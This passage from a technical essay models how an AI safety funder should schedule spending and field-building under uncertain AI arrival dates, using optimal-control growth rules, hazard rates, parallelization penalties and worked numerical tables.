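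In an objective of this kind, the unit used to count money affects the answer. The logarithm of capital is zero when one unit is left, so the choice of unit decides how little remaining money would be as bad as extinction. Suppose a planner has $4 billion and a 50 percent chance of success. If they count in dollars, spending half the money is worthwhile once it raises that chance to 51.6 percent. If they count in millions of dollars, it has to raise the chance to 54.6 percent. Choosing a unit therefore means making an ethical judgement about the value of survival compared with money. Dickens also raised the possibility that AGI would change the economy so much that earlier savings hardly mattered, which would bring the model closer to the basic one.

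### Outcomes between success and failure

Cook and Corlouer let the user define success, which could mean that AGI causes no existential catastrophe, is aligned with human values, or doesn't cause suffering on an enormous scale. They acknowledge that some outcomes fall between success and failure.

The method can handle such outcomes if the planner replaces Q with the average value of the possible outcomes at each level of progress. Suppose that survival with a mediocre future is worth 0.3 and a good future is worth 1. The probability of survival follows the S-curve centred on 10 units, and the probability of a good future follows a curve of the same steepness centred on 15. If the planner counts survival alone as success, the fourteenth unit adds only 2.9 points. With the good future included, it adds 11.4, so a planner who uses the survival curve would stop too early.

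Near misses are harder to handle. If an almost aligned AI could produce an outcome worse than outright failure, a small amount of progress could do harm, and value might fall before it rises as preparedness increases. Cook and Corlouer suggest allowing for near misses by making value depend on both arrival date and preparedness, but their model does not include this.

Some objectives differ more from the basic one. A regulator can cap total risk instead of maximising a probability. Nick Bostrom has proposed an objective that counts only the interests of people alive now, for whom delay is itself harmful.

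### Worlds where effort makes no difference

Cook and Corlouer separate three cases: world A, where success is certain, world B, where effort matters, and world C, where failure is certain. Suppose their probabilities are 30, 50 and 20 percent, and Q is the chance of success in world B. The overall chance of success is then 0.3 + 0.5Q, so a schedule with a higher Q always has a higher overall chance of success. An optimist and a pessimist who agree about world B should therefore follow the same schedule.

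For this reason, Cook and Corlouer tell users to enter the chance of success in world B, not the overall chance. If the chance in world B is 10 percent today, the overall chance is 35 percent. With a steepness of 0.1, a user who enters 35 percent puts the middle of the S-curve 6 units away instead of 22.

The result holds only if the three probabilities are the same for every arrival date. If failure is certain in half of the worlds where AI arrives early but only a tenth of those where it arrives late, effort matters in a smaller share of the early worlds, and the planner should lower the weight on early dates. The result also requires leftover money to have no value. With Dickens's logarithmic value function, money saved is worth something in world A whether or not any research was done, so a planner who thinks world A is more likely should spend less.

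## When effort should rise, fall or peak: the basic solution

In the basic model, a funder weighs the interest earned on unspent money against the risk of spending it too late. Depending on which effect is stronger, the best spending schedule may rise, fall, or rise to a peak and then fall.

### The growth rule for effort

The shadow value of progress, v_R, falls as possible arrival dates pass and ends at zero. Adding up all the falls between time t and the end gives its value at t:

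v_R(t) = ∫ f(s) e^(−d·s) Q'(R(s)) ds, over all dates s from t onward

Q'(R) is the slope of the success function, meaning how much one more unit of progress raises the chance of a good outcome.

The shadow value of money is simpler. It falls at the interest rate:

v_M(t) = v_M(0) e^(−rt)

Let m be the yearly rate at which the shadow value of progress runs down:

m(t) = −v_R' / v_R = f(t) e^(−dt) Q'(R(t)) / v_R(t)

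If m is 10 percent, research finished a year from now is worth about 10 percent less than the same research finished today.

Along the best schedule, the last dollar of effort must be worth as much in research as in the bank, so v_R η x^(η−1) = v_M at every date. If two quantities are always equal, they must also change at the same yearly rate. The right side falls at rate r. On the left, v_R falls at rate m, and x^(η−1) falls at (1 − η) times the growth rate of effort, because more crowding lowers the return on the last dollar. Equating the two rates gives

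m + (1 − η) x'/x = r

and therefore

x'/x = (r − m) / (1 − η)

Effort should grow while money in the bank gains value faster than research loses value through delay, and shrink when the reverse is true. The divisor 1 − η determines how strongly effort responds to the gap between r and m. When crowding is severe, η is close to zero and the schedule stays fairly flat. As η approaches 1, even a small gap produces a steep schedule. At η = 1 the rule no longer applies, because a planner who faces no crowding may do best to spend everything at once.

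### Constant hazard: the same share of money every year

Suppose the success function is linear, so that Q' is a fixed number q, and the hazard is constant, so that f(t) = h e^(−ht). The integral then has a simple value:

v_R(t) = q × h/(h + d) × e^(−(h + d)t)

This falls at the rate h + d, so m = h + d. Research loses value with delay because AI may arrive first, at rate h, and because another catastrophe may strike first, at rate d. The growth rule becomes

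x'/x = (r − h − d) / (1 − η)

Effort rises every year if r exceeds h + d and falls every year if it doesn't.

The rule sets the shape of the schedule, and the budget sets its level. If the funder spends a constant share α of its remaining money each year, money grows at r − α, and so does effort. Setting r − α equal to the growth rate above and solving for α gives

α = (h + d − ηr) / (1 − η)

A schedule with the same growth rate but a lower starting point would leave some money permanently unspent, and one with a higher starting point would run out of money.

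Research done at time t helps only if neither AI nor another catastrophe has come by then, so the expected value of a year's research is proportional to x^η e^(−(h + d)t). A household that spreads its savings over an infinite life and discounts later years maximises a sum of the same form. Trammell (2024) proves in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* that the household's only optimal schedule is to spend a constant share of its wealth. That share equals α when the discount rate is h + d and the curvature parameter is 1 − η.

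### Two forecasts, two slopes

The illustrative calculations below use an interest rate of 8 percent, a discount rate of 2 percent and η = 0.3. The interest rate is close to the 8.5 percent that Cook took from the long-run return on US shares.

A median arrival five years away means a hazard of 13.9 percent a year. Research loses 15.9 percent of its value per year of delay, about twice what money earns. The funder should spend about 19 percent of its money each year on a front-loaded schedule, with effort highest at the start and falling by about 11 percent a year.

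With the median deadline 24 years away, the hazard is 2.9 percent a year and research loses only 4.9 percent a year. The funder should spend about 3.6 percent of its money each year. Since the money earns 8 percent, both money and effort grow by about 4.4 percent a year.

Effort is level when h + d equals 8 percent, which requires a hazard of 6 percent, or a median deadline of about 11.6 years. The table shows the yearly spending rate of a funder that starts with $4 billion.

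| Years from now, if AI has not arrived | 5-year median | 24-year median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $769 million | $142 million |
| 5 | $439 million | $178 million |
| 10 | $250 million | $222 million |
| 20 | $81 million | $346 million |

The middle column declines because the funder has less each year, though it spends the same 19 percent of what it has. It has only a 6 percent chance of reaching the date in the last row before AI arrives.

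The results depend on η, for which Cook gave a 90 percent range of 0.1 to 0.6. The next table shows the share of money the funder spends each year and, in brackets, the growth of effort.

| Parallelization exponent η | 5-year median | 24-year median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.7% (−8.7%) | 4.5% (+3.5%) |
| 0.3 | 19.2% (−11.2%) | 3.6% (+4.4%) |
| 0.6 | 27.7% (−19.7%) | 0.2% (+7.8%) |

Weaker crowding makes each schedule steeper in the direction it already slopes. The funder with the short forecast spends even faster, while the funder with the long forecast almost stops spending and lets its money grow. The discount rate matters proportionally more to the funder with the long forecast. Over Cook's range of 0.5 to 5 percent, with η at 0.3, its share rises from 1.4 to 7.8 percent, while the other funder's rises from 17 to 24 percent.

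The formula is valid only if h + d exceeds ηr, which is 2.4 percent here. Delaying the entire schedule by a year multiplies the research it eventually buys by e^(ηr), because the funder has more money, and multiplies the chance that the research comes in time by e^(−(h + d)). If the gain is larger than the loss, another year's delay is always an improvement, so no best schedule exists. With no discounting, this happens when the median is longer than about 29 years, and a higher interest rate lowers that threshold. Cook estimated that the money committed to effective altruism, the movement that includes most of these funders, had been growing at about 20 percent a year. If that rate lasted forever, the funder with a 24-year median would have no best schedule. Cook's model avoids this because its rate falls to 8.5 percent over time.

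In these calculations, a single funder controls all the money. If two funders hold the two forecasts, each maximises the same kind of sum with its own value of h + d. Trammell studies this kind of situation, with two funders who have different discount rates and pay for the same public good. If both commit to their schedules at the outset, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date and the patient one pays for everything after it, so a funder that expects AI soon would spend first while the other invested. If they can react to each other, many outcomes are possible. In the one where they still take turns, the impatient funder also has an advantage, because it can spend its money sooner and leave the later years to the other.

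### A hump when the hazard rises

If the hazard changes over time, m changes too. The case without discounting is the easiest to solve. With linear success and d = 0, the integral for v_R adds up the probability of every arrival date after t, which is the survival probability G(t) times the constant q. Its rate of decline is f(t)/G(t), which is the hazard itself. The growth rule becomes

x'/x = (r − h(t)) / (1 − η)

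If the hazard h(t) starts below the interest rate r and rises past it, effort follows a hump-shaped path that peaks when h(t) = r. Early on, the funder does better to wait, because AI is unlikely to arrive in the coming year and the money earns interest. Later, each year of waiting brings a bigger risk of being too late, so the funder spends down its remaining money.

The earlier forecast has a median of 2040, measured from 2022, and a hazard that rises linearly from zero. With this forecast and an interest rate of 8 percent, effort peaks after 18.7 years, late in 2040. The funder starts by spending 4.2 percent of its money a year. At the peak, it spends 12 percent of its remaining money a year, and effort is 2.9 times its starting level. After the peak, the share spent each year keeps rising, while the dollar amount falls.

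The most likely arrival date under this forecast is 2037, more than three years before effort peaks. The funder should still be increasing its effort in 2037. It will be spending then only if AI has not arrived, so it should compare the return on its money with the hazard. The hazard in that year is 6.5 percent, and the funder's money earns 8 percent.

With a linear hazard and these values, effort peaks after the most likely arrival date whenever the median is more than about 15 years away. With a 24-year median, effort peaks at 33 years, 13 years after the most likely date, and there is only a 26 percent chance that AI will not have arrived by then. With a 5-year median, effort peaks in less than a year and a half, well before the most likely date.

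Discounting makes effort peak earlier. Adding the 2 percent discount rate to the 2040 forecast moves the peak from 18.7 years to 15.5, almost exactly the most likely arrival date.

Cook and Corlouer found a late peak in their second model too. In that model, the community's direct work goes out of date quickly, so a year's work helps mainly if AI arrives soon afterwards. The shadow value of direct work therefore roughly follows the density f(t), and m is roughly d − f'/f. At the most likely arrival date, f' is zero, so m is about 2 percent, the discount rate. The community's capacity is growing by at least 20 percent a year at that point, so effort is still rising. In all nine combinations of timelines and difficulty that Cook and Corlouer tried, the heaviest spending began after the most likely arrival date.

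### The same hump in household spending

Economists have studied this hump in the consumption of people who don't know how long they will live. *Consumption over the life cycle* (Hansen and İmrohoroğlu, 2008) models people who start work at 21, retire at 65 and die by 100 at the latest, with the survival odds of Americans born in 1950. A person who saves for old age may die before spending the money, just as a funder may still hold money when AI arrives. The risk of death acts as the hazard and rises with age.

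When the interest rate equals the person's rate of impatience, consumption falls throughout life because of the risk of death. When the interest rate is 2 percentage points higher than the rate of impatience, consumption rises until the annual risk of death exceeds 2 percent, then falls.

The hump disappears if people can buy annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives. Annuities pay survivors more because they pay nothing to the dead, and at a fair price the extra return exactly offsets the risk of dying, so consumption rises throughout life. A funder could do the same only if someone would pay it now in exchange for money after AI arrives. The funder would find this deal attractive in the basic model, where leftover money has no value, but the other party would have to expect that money to be useful in a world with transformative AI.

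US household consumption peaks at around age 52, earlier than the model predicts. Hansen and İmrohoroğlu's fuller model, which includes public pensions, also puts the peak too late. Uncertainty about the length of life can explain why consumption rises and then falls, but not why it peaks when it does, so households must be responding to something else as well. No comparable record exists for safety funders, so nobody can check the timing of the AI version in the same way.

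### A known deadline

If everyone knows that AI will arrive at date T, research done at any time before T is worth the same, because it will be ready when it is needed. The shadow value of progress is then constant, and m is zero. Effort grows throughout at

x'/x = r / (1 − η)

or 11.4 percent a year with the values above. The discount rate has no effect, because every schedule leads to a success or failure on the same date. The success function has no effect either, as long as it increases, because the best schedule is simply the one that produces the most research by T.

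Uncertainty about the deadline can make spending fall over time instead of rise, even when the typical wait is the same. With $4 billion and a known deadline in ten years, the funder starts at $335 million a year and raises its spending to $1.05 billion a year by the end. With the same budget, a constant hazard and a ten-year median, it starts at $373 million and cuts its spending by 1.3 percent a year. The funder can collect interest without risk until late in the decade if it knows the deadline, but otherwise it may lose whatever it has saved at any moment.

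The deadline rule also applies to any period when arrival is impossible. If a funder is certain that AI can't arrive in the next three years, effort should grow by 11.4 percent a year during that time, whatever the forecast for later years. This explains the low initial spending under a fitted log-normal forecast.

### When extra progress is worth less and less

A concave success function, meaning one with diminishing returns, moves effort earlier. An example is the logarithmic function for problems of unknown difficulty. Research finished now helps at early arrival dates, when little progress exists and each unit adds a lot, while research finished later helps only at late dates, when progress has built up and each unit adds less. The shadow value of progress therefore falls faster than under linear success, so m is higher and the growth rule gives slower growth or a steeper decline in effort.

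In the earlier example with two possible arrival dates, the funder spends 2.29 of its four units of money in the first year under linear success. Under logarithmic success, it spends 3 units in the first year and a third of a unit in each later year.

With a constant hazard and logarithmic success, once progress is growing at a steady rate, effort grows at r − h − d instead of (r − h − d)/(1 − η), and the funder spends a share h + d of its money each year. For the forecast with a 24-year median, growth in effort drops from 4.4 to 3.1 percent a year, and the share spent rises from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. Crowding no longer affects either the growth rate or the share.

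If the success function is S-shaped, effort can rise and then fall even when the hazard is constant. On the lower part of the curve, each unit of research makes the next one more valuable, so m is low and effort grows quickly. Past the steep part, extra research adds less and less, so m rises and effort falls. The funder therefore concentrates its spending in the years before it expects to be reasonably safe.

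### Where the formulas stop working

A linear success function can't be right at every level of progress, since the probability of success can't exceed 1. It approximates the true curve for a planner whose effort moves progress only a short way along it, so that the slope hardly changes. This describes a donor who adds a small amount to a large field, but not the funder with $4 billion.

With money counted in millions of dollars and η = 0.3, spending $142 million a year adds 4.4 units of progress a year. In Cook and Corlouer's medium case, the chance of success is 10 percent today and reaches 50 percent after 22 more units. If research alone determined success, the funder with the long forecast would reach 50 percent in about five years. Extending today's slope in a straight line would give only 30 percent by then. The formula therefore bases this funder's schedule for decades on a slope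 that nearly triples within five years.

The S-curve may also explain why the formula for α disagrees with the full model. In the formula, a higher interest rate lowers the share of money the funder should spend, because unspent money grows faster. Cook and Corlouer found the reverse in the full model, where assuming slower growth of money lowered the best spending rate. A funder whose money grows slowly is poorer over its lifetime, and wealth changes the best schedule under an S-curve but not under linear success. The full model differs in other ways too, so the S-curve may not be the only cause.

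The log-normal forecast with a median of 2040 has a long tail, and its hazard never exceeds 4.5 percent. At 8 percent interest and no discounting, effort therefore keeps growing and never peaks. With linear success, there is no best schedule, because the hazard falls towards zero. Even with a discount rate of 2 percent, h + d eventually drops below the 2.4 percent that the funder needs. That happens more than 800 years from now, but it still lets the funder gain by postponing its spending forever. The gains from waiting are limited under a success function that levels off near 1. Cook and Corlouer also compute their schedules only up to 2100 and require the funder to have spent everything by then.

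Dickens's model, which gives leftover money a value, produces a hump with log-normal arrival dates. But *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021) reports spending as a share of remaining capital, and that share can fall while dollar spending rises. For example, a funder that earns 5 percent a year and spends 3 percent has growing capital, so it can spend a slightly smaller share each year and still spend more dollars. The result fits the share formula, in which a lower hazard means a lower share, but it doesn't show that dollar spending should fall after the median date.

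A schedule that follows the growth rule is not always the best one. Under linear success it is, provided h + d exceeds ηr, because each year's spending has diminishing returns and adds to the objective separately from every other year's. Under an S-curve, a schedule that bets on early arrival and one that bets on late arrival can both follow the rule. The late bet may beat every slightly different schedule and still be worse than the early bet, so the planner has to calculate the chance of success for each.

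## When the best schedule is to spend everything at once

The growth rule for effort divides by 1 − η, so it is undefined at η = 1. At that value there is no crowding, so spending faster does not make each dollar less effective. The best schedule is therefore to spend the whole budget on the date when a dollar does the most good.

### The switching function

With η = 1, the Hamiltonian of the basic model becomes

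ℋ = f(t) e^(−dt) Q(R) + v_M r M + (v_R − v_M) x

Effort x now appears only in the last term, multiplied by the *switching function* v_R − v_M, which is the value of a dollar spent on research minus the value of a dollar saved. Each extra dollar of effort changes ℋ by this same amount, so the planner should spend as fast as possible when the switching function is positive and spend nothing when it is negative. Engineers call a control that jumps between its limits *bang-bang*, and a best choice that lies at a limit is a *corner solution*.

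If η is below 1, the planner never cuts spending to zero while money remains, because the first dollars spent in a year buy far more research than later ones.

Spending "as fast as possible" is only well defined if there is a limit on the spending rate. The lecture slides *Variational Methods & Optimal Control* note that a linear problem generally has no solution unless the control has bounds. The basic model limits how much money the funder has but not how fast it can spend it, so the best schedule is a spike that spends the whole fund in an instant.

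### The date of the spike

Suppose success is linear and there is no discounting. A dollar invested until date t grows to e^(rt) dollars, and the research it buys counts only if AI has not yet arrived, which has probability G(t). The dollar's value is therefore proportional to e^(rt) G(t), which grows at the rate r − h(t). If the hazard h(t) rises over time, this value peaks when h(t) = r, which is also when effort peaks in the case with crowding.

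For the forecast with a median of 2040 and a linearly rising hazard, the best date to spend everything is 18.7 years after 2022, when the fund has grown from $4 billion to $17.9 billion. There is a 53 percent chance that AI arrives first and the funder never spends anything. Even so, waiting buys on average 2.1 times as much research before AI arrives as spending everything in 2022 would.

The hump turns into the spike as η approaches 1. If the hazard rises by k each year and reaches r at date T, the growth rule gives

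x(t) = x(T) e^(−k(t − T)² / (2(1 − η)))

This is a bell curve centred on T, with a standard deviation of √((1 − η)/k) years. In the 2040 forecast, where k is 0.43 percentage points a year, the standard deviation is 12.8 years at η = 0.3, 4.8 years at 0.9 and 1.5 years at 0.99. The centre stays at late 2040.

With a known deadline, waiting earns interest and loses nothing, so at η = 1 the funder should hold everything until the last day. Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project treats hoarding until the last possible year as obviously wrong. A model with this result must omit something, either crowding or work that takes time regardless of funding.

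### Which diminishing returns spread the spending

A concave success function doesn't spread out the schedule when the hazard is constant and h + d is above r, even though each extra unit of progress is worth less than the one before.

When h + d exceeds r, spending everything now gives the highest average progress across arrival dates, with each date weighted by its probability and its discount. A dollar spent later buys more research, but that research comes too late for the early dates, and this loss is bigger than the gain. Spending everything now also gives the same progress at every date, and for a given average, a concave function of progress has its highest expected value when progress does not vary. A funder with a five-year median and η = 1 should therefore spend all $4 billion today, whether success is linear or logarithmic in progress. With crowding at η = 0.3 and linear success,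 it would spend 19 percent a year.

The argument fails for an S-shaped success function, because on the lower part of the curve a planner may prefer a small chance of a lot of progress to a guarantee of a little progress.

Research that gets harder as it accumulates has the same effect as a concave success function. Even if each new unit of progress takes more spending than the last, total progress depends only on how much the planner spends, not how fast, so the best schedule is still to spend everything at once.

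When r is above h + d, concave success does spread the spending. Money grows while the planner waits, but the planner also wants some progress in place in case AI comes early, and balances the two by keeping the switching function at zero for a long period. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Singular Arcs* (2008) explain that the usual rule then doesn't determine the control, because every level of effort gives the same ℋ. The planner has to work out which path of effort keeps the function at zero. For the forecast with a 24-year median, logarithmic success and no earlier research, the best schedule spends 61 percent of the money at once and 4.9 percent of the remainder each year.

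### A cap on effort, and waiting for ever

If yearly effort is capped, the best schedule is to spend at the cap over a period instead of spending everything at once. Suppose the field can absorb at most $1 billion a year. The funder with the five-year median spends $1 billion a year from the start, and its $4 billion, earning 8 percent, lasts 4.8 years. The funder with the 2040 forecast spends nothing for 10.4 years, then $1 billion a year until the money runs out in early 2049. This spending period starts 8.3 years before the date when the funder would spend everything without a cap and ends 8.3 years after it, because a dollar spent at the start is worth the same as a dollar spent at the end.

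If r always exceeds h + d and success is linear, the value of a saved dollar grows forever and the funder never spends. With a 24-year median, waiting a century multiplies expected progress by about 22, even though the money has less than a 1 percent chance of still being useful. Crowding makes never spending a rarer result, because r then has to exceed (h + d)/η, which is more than three times h + d at η = 0.3.

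### How large the parallelization penalty is

Cook guesses that η is 0.3, with a range of 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.3, the best 20 percent of a year's spending accounts for about 60 percent of that year's progress. Cook and Corlouer suggest that citation counts or votes on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, could replace the guess, but they did not collect either. In their full model, raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.45 for research and from 0.2 to 0.3 for influence increased the best spending rate.

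Brooks's law, from Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) attributes this to communication, which grows with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 20 people form 190. The rule is based on experience and doesn't provide a value for η. If it holds literally, x^η is also the wrong shape for very large teams, because x^η always rises with spending.

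Economists have tried to measure this penalty using growth models with an exponent on current research effort, often written λ, which plays the same role as η. They call the loss "stepping on toes", because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's results. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines published estimates and finds an average λ of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. The average is higher among studies that measure research effort by labour. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates, mostly between 0.1 and 0.5, though one range reaches 0.85.

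These figures may be too low. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that changes in patent law affect the number of patents without affecting research much. Such noise weakens the measured link between effort and results, and so pushes the estimated exponent towards zero.

Erdil and his colleagues also fitted a growth model to US productivity from 1948 to 2014 and estimated the exponent at 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. Taken at face value, that would mean research is more productive when it is rushed. But research effort and productivity rose together so steadily (their correlation was 0.974) that the 67 years of data carried about as much information as three independent years, too little to rule out an exponent of zero.

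The data do determine the ratio of the exponent to a second number, which describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the US data this ratio is about 0.25. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the same ratio for AI research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. The ratio is useful for forecasting but not for scheduling, because an exponent of 1 with ideas getting harder to find quickly gives the same ratio as an exponent of 0.25 with ideas getting harder to find slowly. In the first case a funder with a short forecast should spend everything now, and in the second it should spread the money over many years.

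Models of AI research usually assume a value for the exponent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) allows for a penalty by letting it be 1 or less, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar parameter.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) compared three groups of AI agents writing research papers in parallel with one group working in sequence. The parallel groups cost $279.60 in total and the single group cost $92.00. The parallel groups reached higher accuracy sooner but achieved less per dollar, partly because they sometimes ran similar experiments before seeing each other's results. A single comparison is not enough to fit an exponent.

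Someone who has managed a development project can check a value of η by estimating what it would cost to finish the project in half the time. If spending is constant, the total cost of a fixed amount of progress over a project of length T is proportional to T^(−(1 − η)/η). The last column of the table is calculated from this formula. None of the estimates comes from timing such projects.

| Exponent | Field | Basis | Cost of finishing in half the time |
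|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) | AI safety research | Cook's judgement | 5 times as much (512 to 1.6 times) |
| About 0.2 | Research and development in general | Average of statistical estimates, from Sequeira and Neves | 16 times as much |
| 1.33 (standard error about 0.8) | US productivity, 1948–2014 | Statistical fit by Erdil and colleagues | Slightly less than before |

The low end of Cook's interval is hard to believe for a young field. It implies paying 512 times as much to halve a project's length, which few managers would expect. Cook and Corlouer also suspected that crowding was temporarily severe because funders lacked staff to vet projects and had few projects that could absorb more money. They expected this to ease as funders started new projects, but their model keeps η constant.

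A planner who is unsure about η should lean towards spreading the money, because wrongly concentrating it loses far more expected progress than wrongly spreading it. In the 2040 example, if the planner follows the hump for η = 0.3 and the true value is 1, expected progress is about 80 percent of the best possible. If the planner instead spends everything within a single year around the date of the spike and the true value is 0.3, expected progress is about a twelfth of the best possible.

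### Serial depth

However low η is, the basic model lets a planner with enough money finish any amount of research in a day. Some work can't be compressed because its steps have to happen in order. Ord's example is a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He calls the length of such a sequence its serial depth, and thinks that novel, deep research might have a lot of it. He is less sure of this factor than of any other in his essay. In the business examples he had seen, the sequences seemed to last a couple of years at most.

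Work that has to be done in order limits speed differently from crowding, as Amdahl's law shows. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies this result from computing to work with AI agents. If a fraction s of a job has to be done in order and the rest divides perfectly, N workers finish it 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one worker. With s = 10 percent, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast and a hundred are 9.2 times as fast, but no number of workers can be more than ten times as fast. With crowding modeled as x^0.3, ten and a hundred times the effort give only 2 and 4 times the speed, but speed can grow without limit as effort increases.

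Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models should include a ceiling on useful research effort. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the tools for dividing and coordinating it. Better tools raise the ceiling, but building them also takes research.

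For scheduling, a ceiling of this kind works like the cap on yearly effort, but a strict sequence of steps has to be treated differently. Suppose a safety method requires eight steps of a year each. If the median arrival of AI is five years away, there is a 33 percent chance that all eight can be finished in time, however rich the funder is. With a median of 24 years the chance is 79 percent, and it falls to 69 percent if the work starts five years late. Interest earned by saving can't make up for that delay. A funder that is otherwise right to wait should still start long sequences now if they are cheap, and save its money for work that many people can do at once.

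Cook and Corlouer model serial research in another way. They multiply each year's progress by R^α, so existing research speeds up new research when α is positive and slows it when α is negative. A positive α suits a field that learns to split its problems into parts, while a negative α suits one waiting on a few problems that few people can solve. They set α to zero, with a 90 percent interval from −1.5 to 1. The best schedule spent faster in both the serial case (α = −0.5) and the parallel case (α = 0.5) than it did at α = 0. They found the serial result surprising and left it for later work. A negative α reduces the progress made with a given amount of spending but imposes no minimum time, so the planner can still complete a long sequence of research in a day by spending enough.

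Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied how the ceiling rises as tools improve. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Keeping the period fixed would help separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem, which was not possible with the productivity data.

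## Growing the research field before using it

Researchers can teach, so a field can grow much faster than a fund. A planner who controls researchers' time therefore has to choose when they should stop training newcomers and start working on the problem. If they start too early, the field is still small, but if they start too late, AI arrives before they have produced anything.

### The switch from training to research

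Let field size N be a state variable. A share u of the researchers trains others, and the rest do research:

N' = g u N

R' = (1 − u) N

The constant g is the rate at which the field would grow if everyone trained newcomers. The illustrative calculations below use g = 25 percent a year, no discounting and a linear success function, and they ignore crowding unless stated otherwise.

A researcher who spends a year training others adds a quarter of a researcher to the field. If the planner expects AI in eight years, that quarter will supply about two years of research, in exchange for the one year the trainer gave up. With four years to go, the gain and the loss are equal. In general, if each trainer adds g researchers per year, people should train others while the expected remaining time exceeds 1/g, and then do research.

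The Hamiltonian gives the same rule. The terms that contain u are

u N (g v_N − v_R)

where v_N is the shadow value of one more researcher. The shadow value of research is q G(t), the slope of the success function times the survival probability. Once training has stopped, an extra researcher adds one unit of research in every year before AI arrives, so v_N is q G(t) times the expected remaining time. The bracket is therefore positive when g times the expected remaining time exceeds 1. Because u enters linearly, the best schedule is a corner solution in which everyone trains and then everyone does research. The planner switches only once if the expected remaining time shrinks as the years pass.

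With a known deadline in ten years, the optimal plan is to spend the first six years training new researchers, which grows the field to 4.5 times its original size, and the last four doing research. This produces 17.9 researcher-years of work for each original researcher, compared with 10 if the field did research from the start. Switching to research a year too early or too late reduces the total by less than 4 percent.

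In the equations, newcomers are fully trained from the first day. If training takes two years, the switch should come with six years left instead of four. For the same reason, Forethought considers outreach to school and university students much less valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 than if it happens in 2035 or 2045.

### When the switch never comes

With a constant hazard and a five-year median, the expected time until AI arrives is 7.2 years. If AI hasn't arrived after a decade, the expected remaining time is still 7.2 years. This is always more than four years, so a planner who follows the rule keeps training forever.

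| Year of the switch | Size of the field, compared with today | Chance that AI has not arrived by then | Expected research per starting researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 100% | 7.2 years |
| 5 | 3.5 | 50% | 12.6 years |
| 10 | 12 | 25% | 22 years |
| 20 | 148 | 6% | 67 years |

Each extra year of training raises the expected amount of research by about 12 percent, yet a field that trains forever does no research. There is therefore no best date to stop training, because a later one is always better. A funder has the same problem when the growth rate of its money, g, exceeds the hazard rate. With g = 25 percent and a constant hazard, this happens whenever the median deadline is more than 2.8 years away.

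In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considers it obvious that movement building can't always be better than direct work. The two equations fail because they assume that the deadline never gets closer, the supply of recruits never runs out, and the thousandth researcher is as useful as the first.

### What brings the switch back

When the hazard rises over time, the expected remaining time shrinks. If the hazard rises linearly from zero and the median is still five years away, the expected remaining time falls to four years after about 20 months. The field should then switch from training to research, and there is a 93 percent chance that AI won't have arrived by that point. Training first raises expected research by only 5 percent compared with doing research from the start.

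Starting from 2022, with a median AI arrival date of 2040 and a rising hazard alone, the switch from growing the field to using it comes after an absurd 55 years. By then the field would have grown more than 800,000-fold, and the chance that AI hadn't arrived would be about one in 600.

A limited supply of recruits gives more sensible dates. Suppose growth slows as the field approaches a ceiling Nmax:

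N' = g u N (1 − N/Nmax)

Training should now stop when g(1 − N/Nmax) falls to the hazard rate. With the constant hazard and a five-year median, training stops at 45 percent of the ceiling, which takes about eight years for a field that starts at a tenth of the ceiling. With a 24-year median, training lasts 17 years and stops at 88 percent of the ceiling, and the field has a 61 percent chance of getting that far before AI arrives.

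Crowding also makes some research worth doing from the beginning, because the first few researchers achieve much more per person than later ones. If research output scales as the number of researchers to the power 0.3, the two equations become the basic model with researchers in place of money and g in place of the interest rate. For the five-year median, 36 percent of the field should always do research while the rest train others. A constant split like this only works for medians under about nine years. With a longer median, the field grows so fast compared with the hazard that waiting is always better, despite the crowding.

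With these repairs, the number of trainers rises with the field, then falls as the deadline approaches or recruits become scarce. Research levels off, because a planner can't use up researchers faster at the end the way a funder can spend its last money. Research falls only if the field loses people. If 5 percent leave each year, the field with the rising hazard and five-year median should switch after nine months instead of 20, because some recruits will leave before AI arrives. After the switch, both the field and its research shrink.

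If recruits are limited, people leave and the hazard is constant, the field never stops training. With a median of five years until the deadline and 5 percent of members leaving each year, the field should settle at about 20 percent of its ceiling, with a quarter of its members training replacements.

A fuller model has a similar steady state. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) studies a movement that divides both money and people between recruitment and direct work. If the movement is patient enough and returns to recruitment diminish, its size and the shares of people doing each kind of work approach constants. Spending on recruitment and spending on direct work grow at different rates, so almost all the money eventually goes to one of them. That may be recruitment if people are much scarcer than money.

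This applies better to long forecasts than to short ones. In the model, a movement counts as patient if its discount rate is lower than the return on money minus an adjustment for rising wages. With an 8 percent return, wages rising by 2 percent a year and logarithmic value, the limit is 6 percent. If the arrival of AI ends the movement's useful work, the discount rate should include the hazard of that arrival. A movement whose median forecast is 24 years then has a discount rate of 4.9 percent and passes, while one with a five-year median has a rate of 15.9 percent and fails. The steady state may also take a very long time to reach. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere 2020), an early draft of the work, plots paths over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years.

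### Estimating how fast a field can grow

Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If g were in that range, the switch would come with four to ten years left.

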